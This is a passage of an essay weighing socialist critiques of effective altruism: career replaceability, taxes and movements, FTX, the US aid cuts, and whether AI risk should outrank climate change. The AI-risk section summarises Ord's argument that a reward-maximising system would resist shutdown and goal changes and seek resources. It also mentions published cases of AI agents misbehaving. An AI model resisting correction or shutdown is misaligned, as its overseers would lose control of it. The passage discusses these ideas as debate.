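In Current Affairs, Robinson says the lecture advises people who think tobacco companies do harm to work for them. The passage he quotes is about investments, whose profits would pay for things like lobbying for tobacco control. In a footnote, he compares this reasoning to that of a billionaire who offers to save 1,000 lives if he is allowed to set a homeless man on fire. The billionaire would personally kill someone, while a foundation that buys oil shares from another investor mostly changes who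 receives the profits. A foundation might still avoid such shares because it does not want to profit from the damage it opposes.

### Taxes and mass movements

Robinson's political objection is stronger. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* ends with four suggestions: give regularly, plan how to bring EA into your life, join the community, and tell others. Singer's *The Life You Can Save* has a seven-step plan in which the only political step is to ask representatives to direct foreign aid to the world's poorest people. Neither *Doing Good Better* nor Singer's later *The Most Good You Can Do* mentions organising drives such as Fight for 15, the American campaign for a $15 minimum wage. Robinson wants the state to take money from Wall Street and spend it where it does more good.

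Suppose the law student spends a year campaigning for a tax that would take another $10,000 a year from each of 10,000 corporate lawyers. It would raise $100 million a year, a thousand times what she could donate. If the tax lasted ten years and all the money went to programmes as good as GiveWell's, her year of campaigning would be worth more than a year of donations if it had better than a one-in-10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. If only one dollar in a hundred went to such programmes and the rest did little good, she would need a one-in-100 chance. Robinson is right about how much a tax can raise, but he compares a whole law with one person's donations. The value of the student's campaigning depends on how much she can do to get the law passed and how the government would spend the money.

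An earlier socialist critic of 80,000 Hours, in *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist*, objected to considering each person's choice separately. The critic argued that replaceability does not apply to activists, because a movement that loses a committed member may not find another. Advice that is sound for one person can then do harm when an organisation gives it to thousands. If it takes 1,000 campaigners a year to win a tax, each might decide that her own effort won't matter and join a law firm instead. Together they would donate $100 million that year but lose a tax that would have raised as much every year.

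The philosopher Alexander Dietz sees this kind of neglect of collective obligations as the core of the political objection to EA. Berkey disputes this view in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2019). In an earlier paper, which Robinson discusses, Berkey argued that people who call systemic change more effective than charity are using EA's own premises. If they are right, effective altruists should work for systemic change. Robinson accepts this and says that someone could technically be a socialist effective altruist, but he replies that the movement's actual leaders know little about politics and spend their time debating how rich people should use their money.

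Chappell turns Berkey's point into a dilemma. If the evidence suggests that working for systemic change is the better bet, EA's principles recommend it, and if not, the critic has no grounds for preferring it. The evidence need not come from randomised trials. Someone who thinks the civil rights movement greatly improved society can cite its record in favour of similar campaigns today. Chappell also expects EA's large funders would pay for systemic change, and smaller donors would coordinate, if someone showed them that it would do more good.

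This defends EA's principles, but Robinson objects to what the movement does, and Chappell says such sociological questions are of limited philosophical interest. Robinson's argument also lacks an estimate of what one more person in a movement achieves. Near the end of the essay, he half-jokingly invites effective altruists to send cheques to Current Affairs because independent media offer "huge 'bang for the buck'". This appeal to cost-effectiveness supports Berkey's point.

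Matthew Adelstein, the student who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, replied to Robinson and later answered similar objections from Crary, who had debated Singer. In his answer to Crary, he said that effective altruists had pushed for criminal justice reform until they found that other work did more good. He said that malaria nets had saved well over 200,000 people and that promoting a socialist revolution was generally less effective. Even if Crary were right about systemic change, he argued, effective altruists should change their priorities rather than disband. One forum reader accused him of attacking a straw man and making it harder to understand why people dislike the movement. Singer had made a similar case in Boston Review, arguing that treating the symptoms of poverty saves lives and is sometimes the best anyone can do.

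### The collapse of FTX

In September 2022 Robinson described Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, as a business that helped people commit fraud. FTX collapsed two months later. Yascha Mounk, in *the problem with effective altruism*, writes that Bankman-Fried had misappropriated much of the cash customers had entrusted to him and received a 25-year prison sentence.

Robinson had criticized the cryptocurrency business in general and had not discovered the theft, but he judged Bankman-Fried more accurately than MacAskill did. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal Logos, quotes text messages from March 2022 in which MacAskill suggested Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk as a partner in buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

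The case also shows a limit of the replaceability argument. An oil engineer can say that someone else would have done the same job, but a founder who steals from customers can't assume that another founder would have stolen from them. MacAskill had listed entrepreneurship as a clear example of a morally innocuous career. Chappell and MacAskill accept rules against theft, so the fraud does not refute their principles. After the scandal, John Q (2023), in *In defence of effective altruism*, wrote that rejecting an idea because a bad person holds it is the worst form of personal attack, and noted that most economic research on aid and welfare takes EA's premise for granted.

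Robinson's worry about the movement's dependence on a few billionaires held up better. According to Mounk, MacAskill served on the board of the FTX Future Fund, which gave $30 million to a British charity whose board he also chaired. Bankman-Fried's foundation also funded the $20,000 prize in the contest for which Hoel wrote his critique. Chappell excludes the effects of relying on such donors from his defence.

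The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned in November 2022 and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which manages Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's giving, kept funding global health, but at a lower rate. It gave $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022, according to Chappell. In October 2023 it promised $300 million over three years, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). The drop does not measure the damage from FTX, because Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

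### The cuts to American aid

In early 2025 the US government halted aid projects, froze payments and cancelled programmes. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) lists 25 grants, worth $53 million, that GiveWell made in response. Two-thirds of that money went to preventing and treating malaria, and other grants paid for treating malnutrition and syphilis. GiveWell directed a total of $427 million in 2025 and expected to save about 86,000 lives.

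The United States spent more than $60 billion on foreign aid in 2023, though much of that was not for health. GiveWell's total for 2025 is less than 1 percent of that. A cut of even a tenth of US aid would be over a hundred times what GiveWell granted in response. This supports Robinson's claim that private donors cannot match a state. It also makes Singer's political step, which Robinson ridiculed, look more important, because a small change in the aid budget can outweigh everything GiveWell's donors give.

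EA's funders have since increased their planned giving. GiveWell first planned to grant at least $500 million in 2026, and later expected to approach or pass $1 billion. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a rise to that amount from the $175 million promised seven months earlier. It gave the main reason as the prospect of more money from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation and other donors, rather than the aid cuts. It called the increase a one-off and warned that much of the expected money depends on "extremely volatile assets".

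The aid budget proved volatile too. American taxpayers had been funding malaria programmes on a scale no charity could reach, but a new administration stopped much of the work within weeks. A tax like the one Robinson wants would raise more money than the law student could ever donate, but a later government could spend it on something else.

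## The dispute over putting AI risk first

Both essays attack a ranking that puts artificial intelligence far above climate change. Torres cites Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* of a 1-in-10 chance of existential catastrophe from superintelligent machines and a 1-in-1,000 chance from climate change. Robinson reviews the "highest priority areas" that 80,000 Hours listed in 2022. AI came first, followed by research into priorities, building effective altruism, and pandemics. Nuclear security and extreme climate change were in a lower group.

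Robinson called the third item, recruiting people into effective altruism, a "moral pyramid scheme", because each recruit does good by recruiting others. He praised 80,000 Hours for warning about pandemics long before COVID-19, but objected that it worried mainly about a pandemic that would kill everyone and said little about whether poor people would get the same care as rich people.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

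Effective altruists choose causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, which they can multiply together to get the good done by an extra dollar. Importance is the good done by solving one percent of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a one percent increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar would increase those resources.

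The comparison with climate change depends largely on how neglected each problem is. 80,000 Hours put spending on climate change at $640 billion a year, while Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* put spending on all longtermist causes, including AI, at roughly $200 million. An extra million dollars would raise the first sum by 0.00016 percent and the second by 0.5 percent, an increase 3,200 times as large in percentage terms. If both problems responded equally to a given percentage increase, climate change would have to be more than 3,200 times as important for the million to do more good there.

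That "if" is the weak point, because doubling a small research budget may achieve little if nobody knows how to make a very capable machine safe. Engineers already know how to turn money into solar panels. Balwit's main examples of tractable work, such as flexible vaccines and early detection of new pathogens, all concern pandemics.

Robinson responded sarcastically to the neglectedness argument that "other people clearly have the climate problem under control". Balwit answers that longtermists are asking where the next dollar does most good, not how society should divide all its money. She thinks almost all of them want society to spend much more on climate change than it does. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about its own list, which it says would have to be "totally different" if everyone followed its advice. This is a good answer to the charge of indifference, but it makes the ranking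 depend on how much others are spending, so the ranking has to change as money and people move into AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, the number of people working on AI alignment and control is still only about 1,000.

The ranking also depends on how much weight a donor gives future people. Torres reports that Greaves and MacAskill valued every $100 spent on making superintelligence safe at a trillion lives, assuming 10²⁴ future people. That implies that $100 cuts the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹², and $1 billion by 10⁻⁵. If only the eight billion people now alive count, $1 billion would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. GiveWell's figure for malaria nets is $5,500, so on these assumptions nets save a little more than twice as many lives per dollar. A donor who thought safety work was three times as effective as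 this would choose it over nets even without counting future people.

### Climate change and the runaway scenario

Torres's essay opens with Tallinn's remark that climate change won't be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself uncontrollably, as probably happened on Venus. Torres then asks why Tallinn thinks climate change isn't an existential risk. A commenter in the forum thread *Phil Torres' article* objected that Tallinn had just said it might be one. Torres's question does drop the condition, but Torres had already quoted it and explained that scientists consider a runaway scenario unlikely.

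Torres and Tallinn agree about the science. In the 2023 interview in Current Affairs, Torres said that climate change will probably not be an existential risk in the longtermists' sense, and that a runaway greenhouse effect is very improbable. Torres objects that 10,000 years of climate damage will seem almost negligible to anyone who compares it with the whole possible future.

Balwit thinks Torres conflates three questions: whether longtermists care about climate change, whether it could cause extinction or permanent collapse, and what to call it. On the third question, she argues that someone who calls one crime a genocide and another a murder is not condoning murder. Longtermists disagree about the second, partly because warming might make war between great powers more likely or hinder recovery from a collapse. Belfield, who defended Ord's book against Torres, disagreed with how Ord prioritised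 climate change.

80,000 Hours has since moved further towards AI. In the version of its list that Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted in January, power-seeking AI systems came first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third. Climate change came last on the main list, just after diseases such as malaria. The organisation had decided in April 2025 to concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and it no longer actively investigates unrelated problems. But the second item on its list, the risk that small groups or authoritarian leaders use AI surveillance and persuasion to entrench their rule, is close to what socialists fear from AI.

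### Robinson's doubts about superintelligence

Robinson's main argument compares superintelligence with the atomic bomb. Before anyone had built a bomb, physicists who thought it feasible could explain how it would work. He wrote that people who warn about superintelligence can't give a similar explanation. He quoted the computer scientist Erik J. Larson, who says that theories about minds evolving out of technology can't be tested the way theories of nuclear chain reactions can. 80,000 Hours had pointed to rapid improvement in computer-generated pictures of cats in hoodies. Robinson thought this proved nothing, because a painted portrait does not climb out of its frame when it becomes realistic enough.

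In *Nathan Robinson’s Primary Argument Against AI Risk*, Adelstein replied to a tweet by Robinson rather than to the essay. He wrote that five degrees of warming would also sound like science fiction. He argued that if most astronomers expected aliens with unknown goals to arrive in 50 years, people would be foolish to ignore them. The analogy assumes that the experts have good grounds for their forecast, which Robinson disputes.

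A better answer is that engineers build AI differently from how physicists built the bomb. Though sceptical about existential risk, El Louadi (2025) explains in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that developers train models on vast amounts of text, which produces billions of numbers they mostly cannot interpret. They often find out what a model can do by testing it afterwards. The lack of a blueprint for a capability is therefore poor evidence that it is out of reach.

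In a footnote, Robinson attacks the assumption that the brain is a kind of computer. 80,000 Hours had written that a powerful enough computer "should be able to simulate the human brain". Karnofsky had imagined replacing each neuron in a brain with a digital one and argued that the resulting mind would be no different. Robinson replies that Karnofsky assumes what he is supposed to prove, that a machine can do everything a neuron does. Robinson is right about the thought experiment, but the argument about risk requires only a machine that can plan, persuade and invent better than people can, whether or not it is conscious or simulates a brain.

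Robinson also objects to "made-up meaningless probabilities". He imagines someone who cannot explain how the technology would work but asks whether you want to take a 2 percent chance. 80,000 Hours concedes that its ranking is surely wrong in places, but defends careful guesses as better than random ones because people who refuse to compare problems still end up choosing between them. Adelstein relies on surveys of AI researchers, quoting one that gave a 10 percent probability to a bad outcome and 5 percent to an extremely bad one such as extinction. Later in the same post he writes of "a 10% risk of AI wiping us out", which is twice the survey's figure for extremely bad outcomes.

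These surveys record opinions about an event with no precedent, so they cannot provide the kind of probability insurers use. Ord's ranking could still hold even if his estimates were far off. If his figure for AI were ten times too high, AI would still be ten times as dangerous as climate change. The two risks would be equal if his climate figure were also ten times too low.

Ord gives a more specific account of why a machine might turn on people than Robinson's talk of computer monsters suggests. A system built to maximise a reward would get less of it if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to resist even if it felt no fear. It would resist changes to its goals and try to gain resources for the same reason. Adelstein adds that goals are hard to specify, since a machine told only to eliminate cancer could do so by killing everyone who might get it. Robinson read Ord's passage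 as "(very creative!) dystopian fiction" and said people should set priorities by looking at what is actually happening.

### Torres's comparison with religion

Torres makes a different objection, that longtermists both fear AI and expect salvation from it. Bostrom wrote that a friendly superintelligence would almost eliminate natural risks such as asteroids, and eliminate or reduce many human-made risks. Tallinn said that if humanity gets AI right, all the other risks become "much more manageable". Torres calls this a literal deus ex machina and compares it to the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to carry believers up to heaven. Similarly, *Big bang, low bar* cites a Washington Post article in which critics found claims about existential risk "closer to a religion than research".

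Balwit replies that most longtermists are not utopians and have no detailed future in mind. The resemblance to religion does not show that the forecast is false, and Bostrom's claim is conditional on someone making the machine safe. But Torres has identified a real hazard in the reasoning. If safe AI would solve every other problem, then money for AI safety also counts as money for fighting climate change and malaria, and no other cause can compete for funding.

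### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Robinson wrote in 2022 that a core property of AI is that it is "unintelligent". He also expected computers to astonish people, and guessed that within decades a program might write songs indistinguishable from the Beatles'. These predictions have held up much better than his claim that AI is unintelligent. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization.

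AI also does a growing share of the research on AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Part of El Louadi's case is therefore out of date, since he wrote in November 2025 that no leading model had ever come up with a new design of its own. But the estimate does not show a runaway process in which each AI quickly builds a better one. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not significantly sped up, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

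Fortune reported that by the middle of that month OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. These are the kind of present evidence Robinson asked for, and they make worries about controlling AI harder to dismiss as fiction.

Together these developments refute the view that machines cannot do difficult intellectual work and support the premise that developers do not fully control what they build. They do not show that extinction is likely, which would also require AI to surpass people in politics, persuasion and practical affairs, pursue harmful goals persistently, and defeat every attempt to stop it. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2026), 80,000 Hours itself answers the question of whether AI could really cause extinction with "We're not certain".

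The strongest sceptics now accept far more about AI than Robinson did. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's achievements on tasks with easily checked answers and its achievements on open-ended tasks. Mathematical proofs are easy to check, so the mathematical results of 2026 come from the kind of task that suits AI best. They expect the pace of change in people and organisations to limit AI's effects, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against its risks, which is an argument from neglectedness that an effective altruist could accept.

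### Whether AI fears distract from other harms

Robinson thought the worst thing about the fear of superintelligence was that it distracts from the real problems that more powerful computers will cause. He listed convincing fake images and videos, easier access to dangerous weapons, and the loss of jobs, including those of artists and designers. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out, told him that he was right and that what effective altruists are selling is "bullshit". The dangers she listed included predictive policing, remote killing, and AI that makes oil and gas companies more efficient.

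Other experts disagree with Gebru. Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who had just left Google, was warning in May 2023 that climate change did not compare with the threat from AI. The field is divided. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one researcher said the biggest risk was ruling out catastrophe, while another was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

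In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

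Reading about existential threats from AI raised people's ratings of its capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause them by 0.18 points. People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

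In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such drop. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, since reading five headlines once is very little exposure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

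Robinson was concerned with idealists' careers as well as public opinion. In careers, AI risk clearly does displace other causes, as Karnofsky's move to AI shows. But Karnofsky gave up work on poverty, rather than work on biased algorithms or fake videos. Effective altruists intend people to switch in this way, and whether it is a mistake depends on how large the risk from AI is.

Warnings of extinction also seem a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and the results favoured talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Someone who fears extinction may therefore do best to campaign on some of the harms that Robinson listed.

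### The movement's record on AI

In his answer to Crary, Adelstein repeated another blogger's list of what effective altruists had achieved in AI. According to the list, they founded the field of AI safety, persuaded large companies to let outsiders test models for dangerous behaviour before release, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), and helped to found Anthropic.

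Critics can use the last two items against the movement. The same list calls the training method the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic now competes with OpenAI and Google to build the most capable models. Crary (2024) charges that longtermists' funders are rushing to build AGI while insisting it is a leading threat to humanity. Tallinn's career fits that charge. According to Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, he co-founded two institutes that study existential risk and invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. A commenter on Adelstein's post thought one could easily argue that EA had helped start the AI arms race.

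Balwit's 2021 defence was that longtermists cannot stop technology by themselves, and that many would slow it down if they could. By working with the safety teams at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, they hope to make safe and defensive technologies arrive before dangerous ones. This defence again relies on replaceability, the assumption that others would have built the systems anyway. But that assumption reduces effective altruists' credit for safer models as well as their blame for the commercial boom. If a rival would have discovered the training method a year later, effective altruists brought both forward by a year. Neither side estimates how large the two effects were.

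### The critics since 2023 and the Sanders bill

In the 2023 interview, Torres said one could make the case that longtermism motivates a fair amount of the research aimed at human-level AI. The emphasis differs from that of the 2021 essay, which mostly complained that longtermists neglect other problems for the sake of AI. According to the encyclopedia article *Émile P. Torres*, Torres has also proposed a moratorium on developing AI. Someone can support a moratorium without accepting any longtermist calculation, because AI might harm people alive now. The critics have continued to publish on AI, including Torres's article for The Nation and Current Affairs's attack on Elon Musk's "creepy plan" for brain chips in its first issue of 2026.

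In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason reported that the bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Robinson had described the fear of superintelligence as keeping young idealists out of the socialist movement. Sanders treats superintelligence as an issue for that movement, and he proposes to address it through law rather than donors, as Robinson wanted to do with Wall Street. He is also asking for more than Balwit thought possible in 2021, when she wrote that a general pause in technological progress seemed "deeply implausible" without a disaster.
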